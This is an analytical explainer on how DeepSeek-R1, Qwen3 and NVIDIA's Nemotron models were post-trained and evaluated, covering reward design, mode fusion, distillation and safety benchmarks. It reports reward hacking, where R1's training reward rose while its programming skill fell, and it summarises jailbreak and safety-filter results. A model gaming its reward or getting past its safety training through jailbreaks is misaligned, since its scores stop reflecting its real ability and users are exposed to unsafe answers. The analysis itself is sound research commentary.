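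DeepSeek applied the helpfulness model only to the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. Some interference remains because GRPO gives one advantage to the whole response. If a summary scores well, training also reinforces the chain of thought before it, regardless of what the reasoning contains.

To train its safety model, DeepSeek collected 106,000 responses labelled safe or unsafe under its own guidelines. The safety model scores each response individually, including both the reasoning and the summary. R1's reasoning could contain instructions for making a weapon even when R1 refuses to give them in the summary.

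The combined reward is

$$R = R_{\text{reasoning}} + R_{\text{general}} + R_{\text{language}}$$

where *R*reasoning is the rule-based check, *R*general is the reward model's score plus a format reward, and *R*language is the language-consistency reward from the first RL stage. The first two terms apply to different prompts. A mathematics problem gets the check, while a general prompt gets a score from either the helpfulness model or the safety model, depending on the dataset it came from.

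A response to a safety prompt gets no reward for usefulness, so a flat refusal can score as well as an answer that explains the danger and suggests something better. The data available for this stage included about 80,000 checkable problems, 66,000 helpfulness prompts and 12,000 safety prompts.

### Why preference rewards came last

The stage ran for 1,700 steps. The first 1,300 continued the reasoning RL, and DeepSeek added general prompts and preference rewards only in the last 400. It also lowered the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.7, because higher temperatures made the model's text incoherent at this stage. If DeepSeek kept the earlier batch size of 32 questions, the last 400 steps covered at most 12,800 questions. Even if all of these were general prompts, they would be only about a sixth of those available.

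DeepSeek kept this phase short because it had seen reward hacking when it trained with the helpfulness reward model. Over about 700 steps, the reward rose while the share of Codeforces programming problems solved fell. The Codeforces axis on the published plot runs from 28% to 36%, so the fall was at most about eight percentage points. DeepSeek attributes this to biases in the reward model, which the language model learned to exploit at the expense of complex reasoning.

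The plot is weaker evidence of reward hacking than DeepSeek suggests. The helpfulness reward model was not meant to measure skill at programming contests, and the model being trained could lose some of that skill while becoming better at conversation. DeepSeek would have needed people to compare answers from early and late in the run to tell reward hacking from such a trade-off. In either case, long training against this reward was reducing the reasoning ability that the earlier stages had built.

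GRPO may make the problem worse. Suppose four wedding toasts are about equally good, and the helpfulness model scores them 3.2, 3.0, 2.9 and 2.9. If the other rewards are equal, the advantages are about +1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. The first toast is strongly reinforced for a lead of 0.2, which may reflect only the reward model's bias toward flattering openings. Four correct answers to a mathematics problem would receive the same rule-based reward, so that reward would produce no update. Learned scores almost never tie, so even a slight bias can steer training across many prompts.

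*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* offers another reason for the order, arguing that preference rewards become feasible only after the earlier stages have made the model's reasoning solid. That may help, but DeepSeek's safeguard was to limit how much the model trained on those rewards. DeepSeek believes that a model needs SFT for work such as creative writing, where no reliable reward exists, and RL for reasoning strategies that human examples don't contain. It later combined all its rewards in a single RL stage for DeepSeek-V3.2.

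### What the two stages gained

The next table follows the model through both stages. DeepSeek-V3 is a useful comparison because DeepSeek trained it as an ordinary assistant from the same base model.

| Benchmark | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 | 70.0 |
| Arena-Hard | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 | 85.5 |
| IFEval | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 | 86.1 |
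| AIME 2024 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 | 39.2 |
| CNMO 2024 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 | 43.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 | 59.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 | 36.2 |
| Codeforces rating | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 | 1,134 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 | 49.6 |
| C-SimpleQA | 64.2 | 66.9 | 63.7 | 68.0 |

Dev3 improved most clearly over Dev2 on Aider-Polyglot, a test of editing code in several programming languages, where its score rose by 19 points. DeepSeek credits the software-engineering examples in the SFT data, which included program repair and web development. IFEval rose by 6.1 points, well beyond the usual variation between runs. Of the benchmarks scored by a judge, AlpacaEval rose by 6.3 points and Arena-Hard by 2.4, which is close to Arena-Hard's sampling error.

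Dev3 still scored below V3 on all three tests of general helpfulness, even though many of its general examples came from V3's training data. V3 had gone through its own RL after SFT, so the gap may be due more to Dev3's lack of preference training than to a lack of examples. The small share of general tokens in Dev3's data could also explain part of the gap.

The final RL stage raised R1's scores by 25.5 points on AlpacaEval, 16.7 on Arena-Hard and 5.2 on IFEval. R1 overtook V3 on the two judged benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, but stayed 2.8 points below it on IFEval, and DeepSeek acknowledges that V3 is still better at following instructions. Slightly more than half of R1's IFEval gain since Dev2 came with the SFT stage, while four-fifths of its AlpacaEval gain came with the RL stage.

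### How much the preference rewards explain

The preference rewards may not account for all of the improvement on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard between Dev3 and R1. The final stage also included 1,300 steps of reasoning RL before those rewards were added, and more reasoning problems alongside them. Scores from a checkpoint at step 1,300 would separate the two effects, but the published results include no checkpoint between Dev3 and R1.

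The extra reasoning RL had an effect. R1's Codeforces rating rose by 283 points in the final stage, far more than in either of the two stages before it, although DeepSeek calls the final gains in mathematics and code marginal. That is a large change even if such ratings are noisy. Arena-Hard's questions are mostly technical, and DeepSeek attributes some of R1's lead over V3 on that benchmark to better reasoning.

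Still, reasoning probably explains only a small part of the jump. The first round of reasoning RL, between Dev1 and Dev2, raised AlpacaEval by 5.7 points but lowered Arena-Hard by 3.8. V3 also beat Dev3 on both benchmarks despite being much weaker at mathematics and programming contests, so a lack of reasoning ability can't explain Dev3's lower scores. The main cause was most likely the preference rewards, together with the general prompts added at the same time.

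The gain may also overstate the improvement that people would notice. V3 made its judgments for the reward model using Arena-Hard's own prompt, so R1 trained on that benchmark's criteria. The overlap is only partial, because GPT-4 Turbo, not V3, judged both benchmarks. If the shared prompt had given R1 a large advantage, Arena-Hard should have improved more than AlpacaEval, which uses a different prompt. But R1 closed about two-thirds of the gap between Dev3's score and 100 on each. This rough comparison can't rule out a bias shared by GPT-4 Turbo and V3, which would raise both scores equally.

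Length seems a less likely explanation. GPT-4 Turbo judged only the summaries, which DeepSeek describes as concise. They averaged 689 tokens on Arena-Hard and 2,218 characters on AlpacaEval, whose score also corrects for length. But without the same figures for Dev3, we can't tell whether the final stage made the summaries longer.

On January 24, 2025, a week after its release, R1 tied for first with OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini-Exp-1206 on Chatbot Arena, in a ranking based on human votes and adjusted for style and length. People evidently liked R1's answers, so its high scores weren't merely an artifact of using models as judges. Dev3 wasn't ranked, so the votes can't be used to measure how much the last stage contributed.

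### What R1 lost

R1 scored 63.7 on C-SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions in Chinese, down from 66.9 at Dev3. The first version of *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the model's weak score to safety training, which led it to refuse certain questions. DeepSeek wrote that R1 could exceed 70% without that training. If so, safety training lowered the score by more than the 3.2 points between the checkpoints, since the rest of the stage would have raised it. R1 may still be capable of answering many of the questions it refuses.

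R1 also scores below R1-Zero on two reasoning benchmarks, with 71.5 against 75.8 on GPQA Diamond and 78.8 against 88.1 on CNMO. The gap appeared at the cold start, and both scores rose slightly in every later stage, so the last two stages didn't cause it. Accuracy on the hardest LiveCodeBench problems also kept rising, from 30.4% at Dev2 to 33.2% at Dev3 and 34.4% at R1.

This contrasts with *Safety Tax* (2025), which trained a reasoning model on safety data for five epochs. Harmful responses became less common, but GPQA accuracy fell with both safety datasets tested. R1 may have avoided such a loss because its safety prompts came in a short phase that also contained reasoning problems. The two projects used different models and training methods, so the comparison only suggests this explanation.

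### Safety with and without the outside filter

DeepSeek's safety report covers R1 both on its own and as part of DeepSeek's official service, which adds a filter called a risk control system. The filter compares the user's message with a list of sensitive keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation and a set of safety standards to V3, whose assessment determines whether the service withdraws the response. The downloadable weights don't include this filter.

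Across six public safety benchmarks, R1 averaged 95.0% with the filter and 85.9% without it. The filtered average is close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 94.6% and V3's 96.3%. The whole difference between R1's two averages comes from HarmBench, where it scored 89.3% with the filter and 35.0% without. HarmBench is the only one of the six for which DeepSeek gives a separate unfiltered score. DeepSeek attributes the low score to questions about intellectual property, such as requests for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World", which R1 failed to refuse. Reproducing song lyrics is a less serious failure than helping with an attack, so the 35% may make the model look more dangerous than it is.

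Hiding the chain of thought raised the bare model's HarmBench score from 35.0% to 58.0%. The reasoning evidently contained objectionable material that the final answer left out, even though the safety reward had covered both. On the other five benchmarks, hiding the reasoning changed scores by at most about one point.

DeepSeek also wrote its own safety test of 1,120 questions, with 20 in Chinese and 20 in English for each of 28 kinds of risk. GPT-4o sorted the responses into three groups: unsafe answers, safe answers that engage with the question and warn about its risks, and plain rejections. Its labels matched human labels on more than 95% of a sample.

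| Model | Unsafe | Rejected | Safe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 5.6% | 69.2% |
| R1 with filter | 8.5% | 27.3% | 64.2% |
| V3 alone | 17.6% | 8.1% | 74.3% |
| V3 with filter | 5.3% | 25.4% | 69.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 17.1% | 60.9% |

The filter cut R1's unsafe answers by two-thirds by rejecting questions. It also reduced the share of safe, informative answers by five percentage points, so it must have blocked some responses that were already acceptable. The figures for Claude and GPT-4o include whatever filters their companies use, so the fairest comparison is with filtered R1.

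Without the filter, R1 was less safe than V3, mainly on questions about illegal activity (28.9% unsafe against 17.3%) and harmful behavior (32.5% against 17.5%). The two models did about equally well on discrimination. DeepSeek writes that R1 handles questions about illegal activity exceptionally well, but this is true only of the filtered service, where the unsafe rate was 6.6%. Because DeepSeek didn't publish safety scores for Dev2 or Dev3, we can't tell whether the last stage made R1 much safer. R1's alignment stages still left it less safe than V3, an ordinary assistant built on the same base.

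DeepSeek then translated its questions into 50 languages and gave five points for a safe answer, four for a rejection and none for an unsafe answer. R1 earned 74.2% of the possible points without the filter and 85.9% with it. V3 scored about one percentage point higher both times. This scoring favors the filter, since a rejection earns almost as much as a safe answer. Even without the filter, R1 scored at least 60% in every language, so its safety training doesn't seem to depend heavily on Chinese and English.

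Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, produced a much larger difference. DeepSeek combined its test questions with jailbreak templates from a collection of 2,232. R1's unsafe rate rose from 25.2% to 85.9%, while V3's rose from 17.6% to 36.4%. With the filter, R1's unsafe rate on jailbreaks was 4.3%, but the service rejected 87.3% of the prompts. R1's safety training therefore worked on many direct questions but mostly failed against jailbreaks. DeepSeek advises developers who deploy R1 to build a similar filter, because without one the downloaded model has only its own training to prevent unsafe answers.

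## How Qwen3 merged two modes and added general RL

Alibaba's Qwen team released the Qwen3 models in April 2025, three months after R1. Each model has a thinking mode, in which it writes a chain of thought before answering, and a non-thinking mode, in which it answers directly. Before Qwen3, Qwen's users had to switch between a chat model such as Qwen2.5 and a reasoning model such as QwQ.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes four stages of post-training for the two flagships, Qwen3-235B-A22B and Qwen3-32B. The stages are a cold start, reasoning RL, "thinking mode fusion" and general RL. Qwen kept training the same weights after reasoning RL, whereas DeepSeek had gone back to its base model for R1. Qwen's scores by stage therefore show how SFT affects a model that has been through reasoning RL, which R1's scores could not.

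### From cold start to reasoning RL

For the cold start, Qwen collected problems in mathematics, code, logic and science with checkable answers. It dropped any that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an older chat model, could solve without a chain of thought. QwQ-32B then wrote several solutions to each remaining problem. Qwen removed solutions with wrong answers, heavy repetition, obvious guesswork or mixed languages, and those whose summary disagreed with the reasoning. It kept the data and training steps to a minimum because it wanted to teach the pattern of reasoning and leave improvement to RL.

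Reasoning RL used GRPO on only 3,995 problems, none of which had appeared in the cold start. The Qwen team chose the hardest problems the model could still learn from. The 235B model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 70.1% to 85.1% in 170 steps.

### Two modes in one model

Thinking mode fusion is a round of SFT that continues from the reasoning-RL model and mixes examples with and without a chain of thought.

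The model generated the thinking examples itself. Qwen had it solve the cold-start problems again and selected solutions by rejection sampling, so that the extra SFT would not weaken what the model had learned from RL. Reusing QwQ-32B's original solutions might have pulled the model back toward a weaker one, since QwQ-32B scores 79.5% on AIME 2024 and Qwen3-32B had reached 83.8% by the end of reasoning RL.

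The non-thinking examples covered code, mathematics, instruction following, creative writing, factual questions, role-play and multilingual tasks. Qwen added extra translation tasks to help with languages that have little training data, and used automatically generated checklists to judge response quality. The Qwen3 Technical Report doesn't give the sizes of the thinking and non-thinking sets or the ratio between them.

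A flag in the user or system message sets the model's mode. The table shows an invented question in both formats.

| | Thinking mode | Non-thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A train leaves at 14:40 and arrives at 17:05. How long is the trip? /think | A train leaves at 14:40 and arrives at 17:05. How long is the trip? /no_think |
| Thinking block | From 14:40 to 16:40 is two hours, and from 16:40 to 17:05 is 25 minutes. | (empty) |
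| Answer | The trip takes 2 hours and 25 minutes. | The trip takes 2 hours and 25 minutes. |

Tags mark the beginning and end of the thinking block. Non-thinking examples keep the tags but have nothing between them, so every response has the same structure. Some thinking examples have no flag, which makes thinking the default. In longer conversations, Qwen inserted flags at random, and the example responses always followed the latest one.

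The empty block also gives developers firmer control than the /no_think flag, because their software can insert it at the start of the response and let the model continue from there. Cho (2025) points out that the flag works only through training, so a model may occasionally reason anyway, whereas inserting the block forces the model to skip the separate reasoning step. The model can still work through the problem in the answer itself.

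### Answering from unfinished reasoning

Qwen3 also lets users set a thinking budget, a limit on the length of the chain of thought. When the model reaches the limit, the software stops the reasoning, adds a fixed sentence saying that time is short and the model must answer now, and closes the thinking block. The model then answers using the reasoning it has produced so far. Qwen did not train the model to do this and reports that the ability emerged from fusion.

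Fusion likely prepared the model to answer from an interrupted chain of thought by training it to answer both after a full chain and after none, since an interrupted chain lies between the two. A model trained only to think gets little training in answering without a conclusion, because the thinking blocks it is trained on almost always end with one.

Qwen shows that the 235B model's scores rise smoothly with the thinking budget on four benchmarks in mathematics, code and science. But these curves are for the finished model, and a capable model might follow the inserted sentence without any fusion training, since it is a plain instruction to answer. Cutting off the stage 2 model's thinking in the same way would test that.

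### General RL

The fourth stage covers more than 20 tasks, each with its own scoring criteria, which Qwen groups under five abilities that do not include safety. Instruction following means meeting requirements on content, format, length and structured output. Format following covers conventions such as obeying the mode flags and placing the thinking tags correctly. Preference alignment aims for more helpful, engaging and natural answers to open-ended questions. For agent ability, the model calls tools over many turns during training and receives real results from the environment. The last group covers specialized settings, such as answering from retrieved documents, where the rewards favor accuracy to reduce hallucination.

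The type of reward depends on how easily a machine can check the answer. If a user asks for exactly five bullet points, a rule can count them. If a question has a reference answer, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scores the response against it. This avoids rejecting correct answers over their wording. A response that says the Suez Canal opened "in November 1869" would fail an exact match with "1869", but a judge model can mark it correct.

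Some requests, such as one for a letter of condolence, have no reference answer, so Qwen trained a reward model for them on human preference data. DeepSeek had trained its helpfulness reward model on another language model's judgments. Qwen considers well-designed rules a protection against reward hacking, but its learned rewards can still be hacked. DeepSeek had kept its preference training short to limit reward hacking. Qwen doesn't report how long its general RL ran or what mixture of tasks it used.

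### What fusion and general RL changed

Qwen tested the 32B model after each of the last three stages. Asterisks mark Qwen's in-house tests.

| Benchmark | Thinking, after reasoning RL | Thinking, after fusion | Thinking, after general RL | Non-thinking, after fusion | Non-thinking, after general RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 | 78.4 | 83.2 |
| Arena-Hard | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 | 88.5 | 92.8 |
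| CounterFactQA* | 50.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 | 64.3 | 66.4 |
| LengthCtrl* | 62.6 | 70.6 | 73.5 | 84.9 | 87.3 |
| ToolUse* | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 | 73.2 | 86.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 | 50.4 | 54.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 | 28.5 | 31.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 | 31.1 | 31.3 |

CounterFactQA contains questions with false premises, which the model should identify instead of inventing an answer. LengthCtrl sets a target length for creative writing, and ToolUse measures the accuracy of tool calls.

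IFEval rose by 12 points in thinking mode, 5.4 from fusion and 6.6 from general RL. Both gains are far larger than the usual variation between runs. R1's gain on IFEval was also split almost evenly between SFT and RL. On Arena-Hard, fusion added 2.6 points, only slightly more than the sampling error for 500 prompts, while general RL added a clearer 4.4 points.

The gains from fusion in thinking mode are surprising, because Qwen's thinking examples were all solutions to reasoning problems, and the instruction-following examples were in the non-thinking data. If Qwen's description of the data is complete, the model transferred what it learned about following instructions from non-thinking mode to thinking mode. After fusion, its IFEval score was 78.4 in both modes. The transfer was limited, though. When asked for a text of a given length, the model still scored about 14 points lower with thinking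 than without, and general RL didn't narrow the gap.

Qwen3-32B scored 86.8 on Arena-Hard before fusion, while R1's checkpoint at the same point scored 73.2, so Qwen3 had less to gain from its later stages. The cold start may explain some of the gap. QwQ-32B, a finished model that scores 89.5 on Arena-Hard, generated the solutions used to train Qwen3 in that stage, and Qwen3 may have picked up QwQ's way of presenting answers along with its reasoning.

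By the end of training, thinking raised scores by about 50 points on AIME but only one point on Arena-Hard. The 235B model even scored slightly higher on Arena-Hard without thinking, at 96.1 against 95.6. After these stages, a model evidently doesn't need a chain of thought to write answers that the judge rates highly.

Another in-house test, ThinkFollow, measures whether the model switches modes correctly when flags appear at random in a conversation. The score rose from 88.7 after fusion to 98.9 after general RL. SFT had taught the model to switch, but not reliably, and general RL then rewarded correct switching, which is what the test measures.

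### The losses in mathematics and code

Most scores rose, but in thinking mode AIME fell by 2.4 points and LiveCodeBench by 2.7. Qwen sampled 64 answers to each of the 30 AIME problems, so the random error of a single score is below one point. The total AIME loss is therefore probably real for these problems, though the last half point could be noise.

The Qwen team conjectures that training on a broader range of general tasks weakened the model's specialized ability on complex problems, a loss the team accepted for the sake of versatility. The results partly fit this explanation, because scores on GPQA Diamond and the knowledge test MMLU-Redux hardly changed, so the losses were limited to the hardest mathematics and code.

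The choice of problems may also have mattered. Most of the AIME loss, 1.9 points, occurred during fusion, before general RL began. The thinking examples in fusion came from cold-start problems the model could already solve, whereas reasoning RL had used the hardest problems it could learn from. Some of the loss might therefore come from training on easier problems rather than from general tasks. R1 improved on AIME during its final RL, which included many reasoning problems, but mathematics isn't one of the five abilities that Qwen's general RL targets.

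The flagship 235B model seems to have lost nothing on AIME, scoring 85.1% at the end of reasoning RL and 85.7% when finished. Qwen may have measured the two figures differently, and it published no full table of results by stage for this model. But if the comparison holds, the loss isn't inevitable, and larger models may have more capacity for both kinds of skill.

Separating these explanations would take runs that Qwen doesn't report:

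- General RL applied directly to the reasoning-RL model would show whether the fusion stage is needed for the gains in thinking mode.
- Fusion with only the thinking examples would show whether the AIME loss comes from adding a second mode or from the extra SFT.
- A score from before reasoning RL would show whether the later stages repaired damage or taught something new. The table starts after that RL, so an IFEval score of 73.0 could be a drop from a higher level or the best the model had ever done.

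None of the 13 benchmarks in Qwen's stage comparison tests safety. The comparison shows how well the model obeys a word limit at each stage, but not how often it helps with a dangerous request.

### How smaller models inherited both modes

Only the two flagships went through all four stages. Qwen trained the six smaller models, from 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, by what it calls strong-to-weak distillation.

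The first phase is ordinary SFT on responses that the teachers generated in both modes. The second is on-policy distillation in both modes, with Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B as the teacher. On-policy distillation suits mode switching well because the student gets a strong correction at the exact token where it goes wrong. For example, if the prompt contains /no_think and the student starts to reason, the teacher will give a very low probability to the first word of that reasoning and a high one to the tag that closes the block.

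Qwen compared this method with RL on the 8B model, starting both runs from the same checkpoint and using only mathematics and code problems.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on teachers' responses | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | 55.6 | not given |
| The same, then RL | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

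Distillation did better than RL on every test with a tenth of the compute, although that figure presumably leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. The Qwen team also measured the share of AIME 2024 problems that the student solved at least once in 64 attempts. It stayed at 90.0% after RL and rose to 93.3% after distillation, a difference of one problem out of 30. The team takes this as a sign that the student learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before. One problem is weak evidence for that, although the AIME 2025 results moved the same way.

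This experiment doesn't cover instruction following or conversation, but the finished models give some idea of how well those passed to the students.

| Model, thinking mode | IFEval | Arena-Hard | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 85.0 | 93.8 | 81.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 85.4 | 91.7 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.0 | 85.8 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.9 | 76.6 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.2 | 8.5 | 10.7 |

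The 8B model follows checkable instructions as well as the 32B model, even though it didn't go through general RL. It scores lower on Arena-Hard, which depends more on knowledge and technical skill. The smallest model's results show that the method can't make up for a lack of capacity.

DeepSeek's distilled models kept less of their teacher's instruction following. In Qwen's tests, the 32B model that DeepSeek trained on R1's examples scored 72.5 on IFEval and 60.8 on Arena-Hard, compared with 83.3 and 92.3 for R1. DeepSeek used only SFT, so the on-policy phase may account for some of Qwen's advantage, though the base models and data also differed. Later developers extended the method to several specialist teachers at once.

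### Keeping the modes apart

Further training can make a model's non-thinking responses more like its thinking-mode ones. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) applied RL to three of the smaller Qwen3 models in non-thinking mode only. The 8B model's accuracy on 90 AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%, and its responses grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens. The paper also scored how much each response resembled the model's thinking-mode text. Responses generated after the RL scored higher than the original non-thinking ones in 94% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change.

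They also measured the difference between the model's internal activations in its two original modes. RL had moved the 8B model's non-thinking activations 56% of the way along the direction toward thinking mode, compared with 40% for the 4B model and 21% for the 1.7B model. Rewarding correct answers seems to lead the model to reason wherever it can, including in the answer when the thinking block is closed. A rule that checks only for an empty block wouldn't detect this. Qwen's own general RL probably caused little such reasoning in the 32B model, whose non-thinking AIME score rose by only 2.5 points.

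SK Telecom, a South Korean company, describes another way to merge the modes in its *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026). It skipped the separate reasoning RL and fine-tuned two copies of one pretrained model, the first on 4.6 million reasoning examples and the second on 2.9 million direct answers. It then averaged their weights, with 80% from the reasoning model. Because averaging alone can leave thinking tags unclosed and cause long reasoning in non-thinking mode, SK Telecom fine-tuned the merged model on prompts that each had both kinds of response. With identical prompts, only the mode setting indicates which kind of response to give, whereas Qwen's model could partly infer the mode from the topic. The last stage was RL on instruction-following prompts in both modes, with a reward of +1 for a correct response, −1 for an incorrect one and a further −1 for misused tags. The finished model scored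 80.4 on IFEval with thinking and 78.6 without, but SK Telecom gives no scores by stage, so its method can't be compared directly with Qwen's. SK Telecom kept the paired prompts for its next model. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) warns that long thinking examples can dominate training, since they contain about 13 times as many tokens as the direct answers.

### Separate models, and a return to one

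Qwen dropped the merged design after three months. It released a non-thinking version of the 235B model on July 21, 2025, and a thinking version on July 25, according to the blogger Simon Willison in *Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507* (2025). Qwen released a 30B pair on July 29 and 30, and Willison, in *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507* (2025), called the split a reversal of April's approach. On the model card for the large thinking version, Qwen writes that the model has only a thinking mode and thinks for longer than before.

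A member of the Qwen team at the time gives the reasons in an essay, *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking*. Many on the team had hoped for a single model that would judge for itself how much reasoning a question needed. The data made this difficult. A good non-thinking model is brief, quick and strict about format, while a good thinking model spends tokens exploring alternatives. The essayist argues that unless developers curate the combined data carefully, the thinking becomes bloated and indecisive, and the direct answers less crisp and less reliable. The essayist concedes that Qwen didn't get all of this right.

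Customers also influenced the decision to split the modes. Many wanted cheap, fast and predictable answers for bulk work such as labeling and rewriting, and gained little from a model that could also think. So the split doesn't prove that merging the modes had hurt quality much. Qwen says in its documentation that the new thinking models are markedly better at following instructions, using tools and matching human preferences, but it had also revised the training, and a merged model with the same revisions might have improved too.

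Qwen also made separate thinking and non-thinking versions of its models for images and video. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes three phases of post-training: SFT on long chains of thought, distillation from stronger teachers, and RL. Distillation now comes before RL, and there is no longer a fusion phase.

Qwen models combined the two modes again in 2026. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) studies hybrid models and tests Qwen3.5, released that February, with and without thinking. Qwen3.8, released in August, has four reasoning-effort settings, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. The lowest turns reasoning off. This is closer to the essayist's idea of a successful merger, in which a model has a smooth range of effort instead of two distinct ways of behaving.

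Less is known about how Qwen trains these newer hybrids. Qwen's public repository describes RL for Qwen3.5 across "million-agent environments" but doesn't give the sequence of post-training stages. DeepLearning.AI listed Qwen3.8's training data and methods as undisclosed, so it is unclear whether the model went through a separate fusion stage. Outsiders can still run Qwen3.8's weights and test how well the levels work. They can't test Qwen4-Max, the largest model of the next generation, in this way because Alibaba launched it in November 2026 without releasing its weights (Stan, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, 2026). Alibaba released the weights of the smaller Qwen4-35B-A3B in December, so outsiders can test that model (TechNode, *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context*, 2026).

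## RLHF as the last stage in the Nemotron models

The chipmaker NVIDIA publishes open models under the name Nemotron, usually with much of their training data. It has changed where it places RLHF in training several times. RLHF was the last stage in models released in spring 2025, but a model released that December had more RL after it. RLHF was last again in early 2026, and then moved to the training of a separate teacher model.

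### Instruction following lost and regained

*Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes three models: Nano (8 billion parameters), Super (49 billion) and Ultra (253 billion). NVIDIA started from versions of Llama that Meta had trained as assistants. It compressed the two larger ones to make them faster, then fine-tuned all three on a mix of direct answers and reasoning from models such as DeepSeek-R1. Mathematics and code made up 97% of the 33 million examples, while chat, instruction following and safety together made up about 0.4%.

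Only Ultra went through reasoning RL, which took about 140,000 GPU-hours. NVIDIA skipped it for the smaller models because its compute was limited and because distillation had worked better than RL for small models in its early experiments, as it had in DeepSeek's.

The table compares IFEval scores for the Llama originals with those of the Nemotron models in reasoning mode.

| Model | Llama original | After SFT | Finished |
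|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 81.8 | 69.9 | 79.3 |
| Super | 92.1 | 81.9 | 89.2 |
| Ultra | 89.2 | 83.2 | 88.9 |

All three models got worse at following instructions and later recovered most of what they had lost. This is better evidence of decline and recovery than anything in the R1 or Qwen3 results, but the decline came before any RL. NVIDIA attributes it to the reasoning-focused SFT. Compression might have contributed in the larger models, but NVIDIA describes no compression step for Nano, which declined the most.

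NVIDIA ran a short stage of RL on instruction following to repair the loss in Super and Ultra. It generated prompts with one to ten detailed instructions and had a program check the responses, much as IFEval does. The algorithm was RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. Training lasted fewer than 120 steps of 128 prompts each. NVIDIA says this improved both instruction following and reasoning, but gives no scores for the stage alone. Because the reward closely resembles IFEval, gains on IFEval may overstate how much better the models became at following other kinds of instructions.

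### What RLHF added to Llama-Nemotron

RLHF came next. For Super, NVIDIA took prompts from HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset, and scored the model's responses with a 70-billion-parameter reward model. It then trained the model on those responses with an online form of Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO). Unlike DPO, which depends only on which response is better, RPO also uses the size of the difference in reward, so it doesn't push two nearly equal responses as far apart.

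Two RLHF rounds of 500 steps raised Super's Arena-Hard score from 69.1 to 88.1. Llama 3.3 70B, the model Super was made from, scored 72.9, so RLHF did much more than restore what earlier training had lost. NVIDIA doesn't report answer lengths before and after RLHF, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the judge's bias toward longer answers.

RLHF also improved Super on every other benchmark NVIDIA used except IFEval. Neither the prompts nor the reward model targeted mathematics, code or science, so NVIDIA speculates that RLHF helped the model make better use of its existing knowledge. Consistent with this, Super rose from 50.0% to 60.0% on AIME 2025 and from 63.8% to 66.7% on GPQA Diamond between SFT and release, without any reasoning RL. The AIME gain amounts to three problems out of 30, and NVIDIA warns that such scores vary considerably between runs.

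The exception matters because NVIDIA had just repaired instruction following. Training to improve either the IFEval or the Arena-Hard score tended to lower the other. NVIDIA therefore merged the weights of different Super checkpoints and chose a result that balanced the two scores. It also tried merging on the other models, but the results were mixed and it released those models unmerged.

Super had no reasoning RL, so its scores can't be used to tell whether RLHF repairs damage from reasoning RL. Ultra did have reasoning RL, but its RLHF lasted only 30 steps, using GRPO with eight responses per prompt. NVIDIA published no scores from the start of that stage, so Ultra's recovery on IFEval could have come from reasoning RL, instruction-following RL, RLHF or all of them.

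Nano received two rounds of offline RPO, which trains on a fixed set of responses the model generated beforehand. The first round trained it to follow the switch between reasoning and direct answers, and the second targeted instruction following. These rounds account for its 9.4-point recovery on IFEval. Nano's score on the first half of AIME 2025 fell from 51.6% to 47.1%, a drop of less than one problem out of 15.

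### A reward model that reasons before scoring

NVIDIA built the Nemotron 3 family from its own base models rather than Llama. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes the smallest, which has 30 billion parameters and uses about three billion for each token. After SFT, NVIDIA ran RL in many environments at once, each a set of tasks with a way of scoring them. The tasks included solving competition mathematics problems, answering in a required data format, and calling tools to help a customer of a simulated bank.

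*NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), an overview of the family, notes that earlier models had separate stages for different tasks. For Nemotron 3, NVIDIA combined the tasks in one stage because training in a single environment often damaged other abilities beyond recovery. The combined stage included instruction following, so it covered some of what NVIDIA had repaired in a separate stage for Llama-Nemotron.

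The smallest Nemotron 3 model is an exception to the usual order because its RLHF stage came between two rounds of multi-environment RL. NVIDIA doesn't explain the second round. It may have been used to recover abilities that RLHF had weakened, but showing this would require scores from before and after RLHF.

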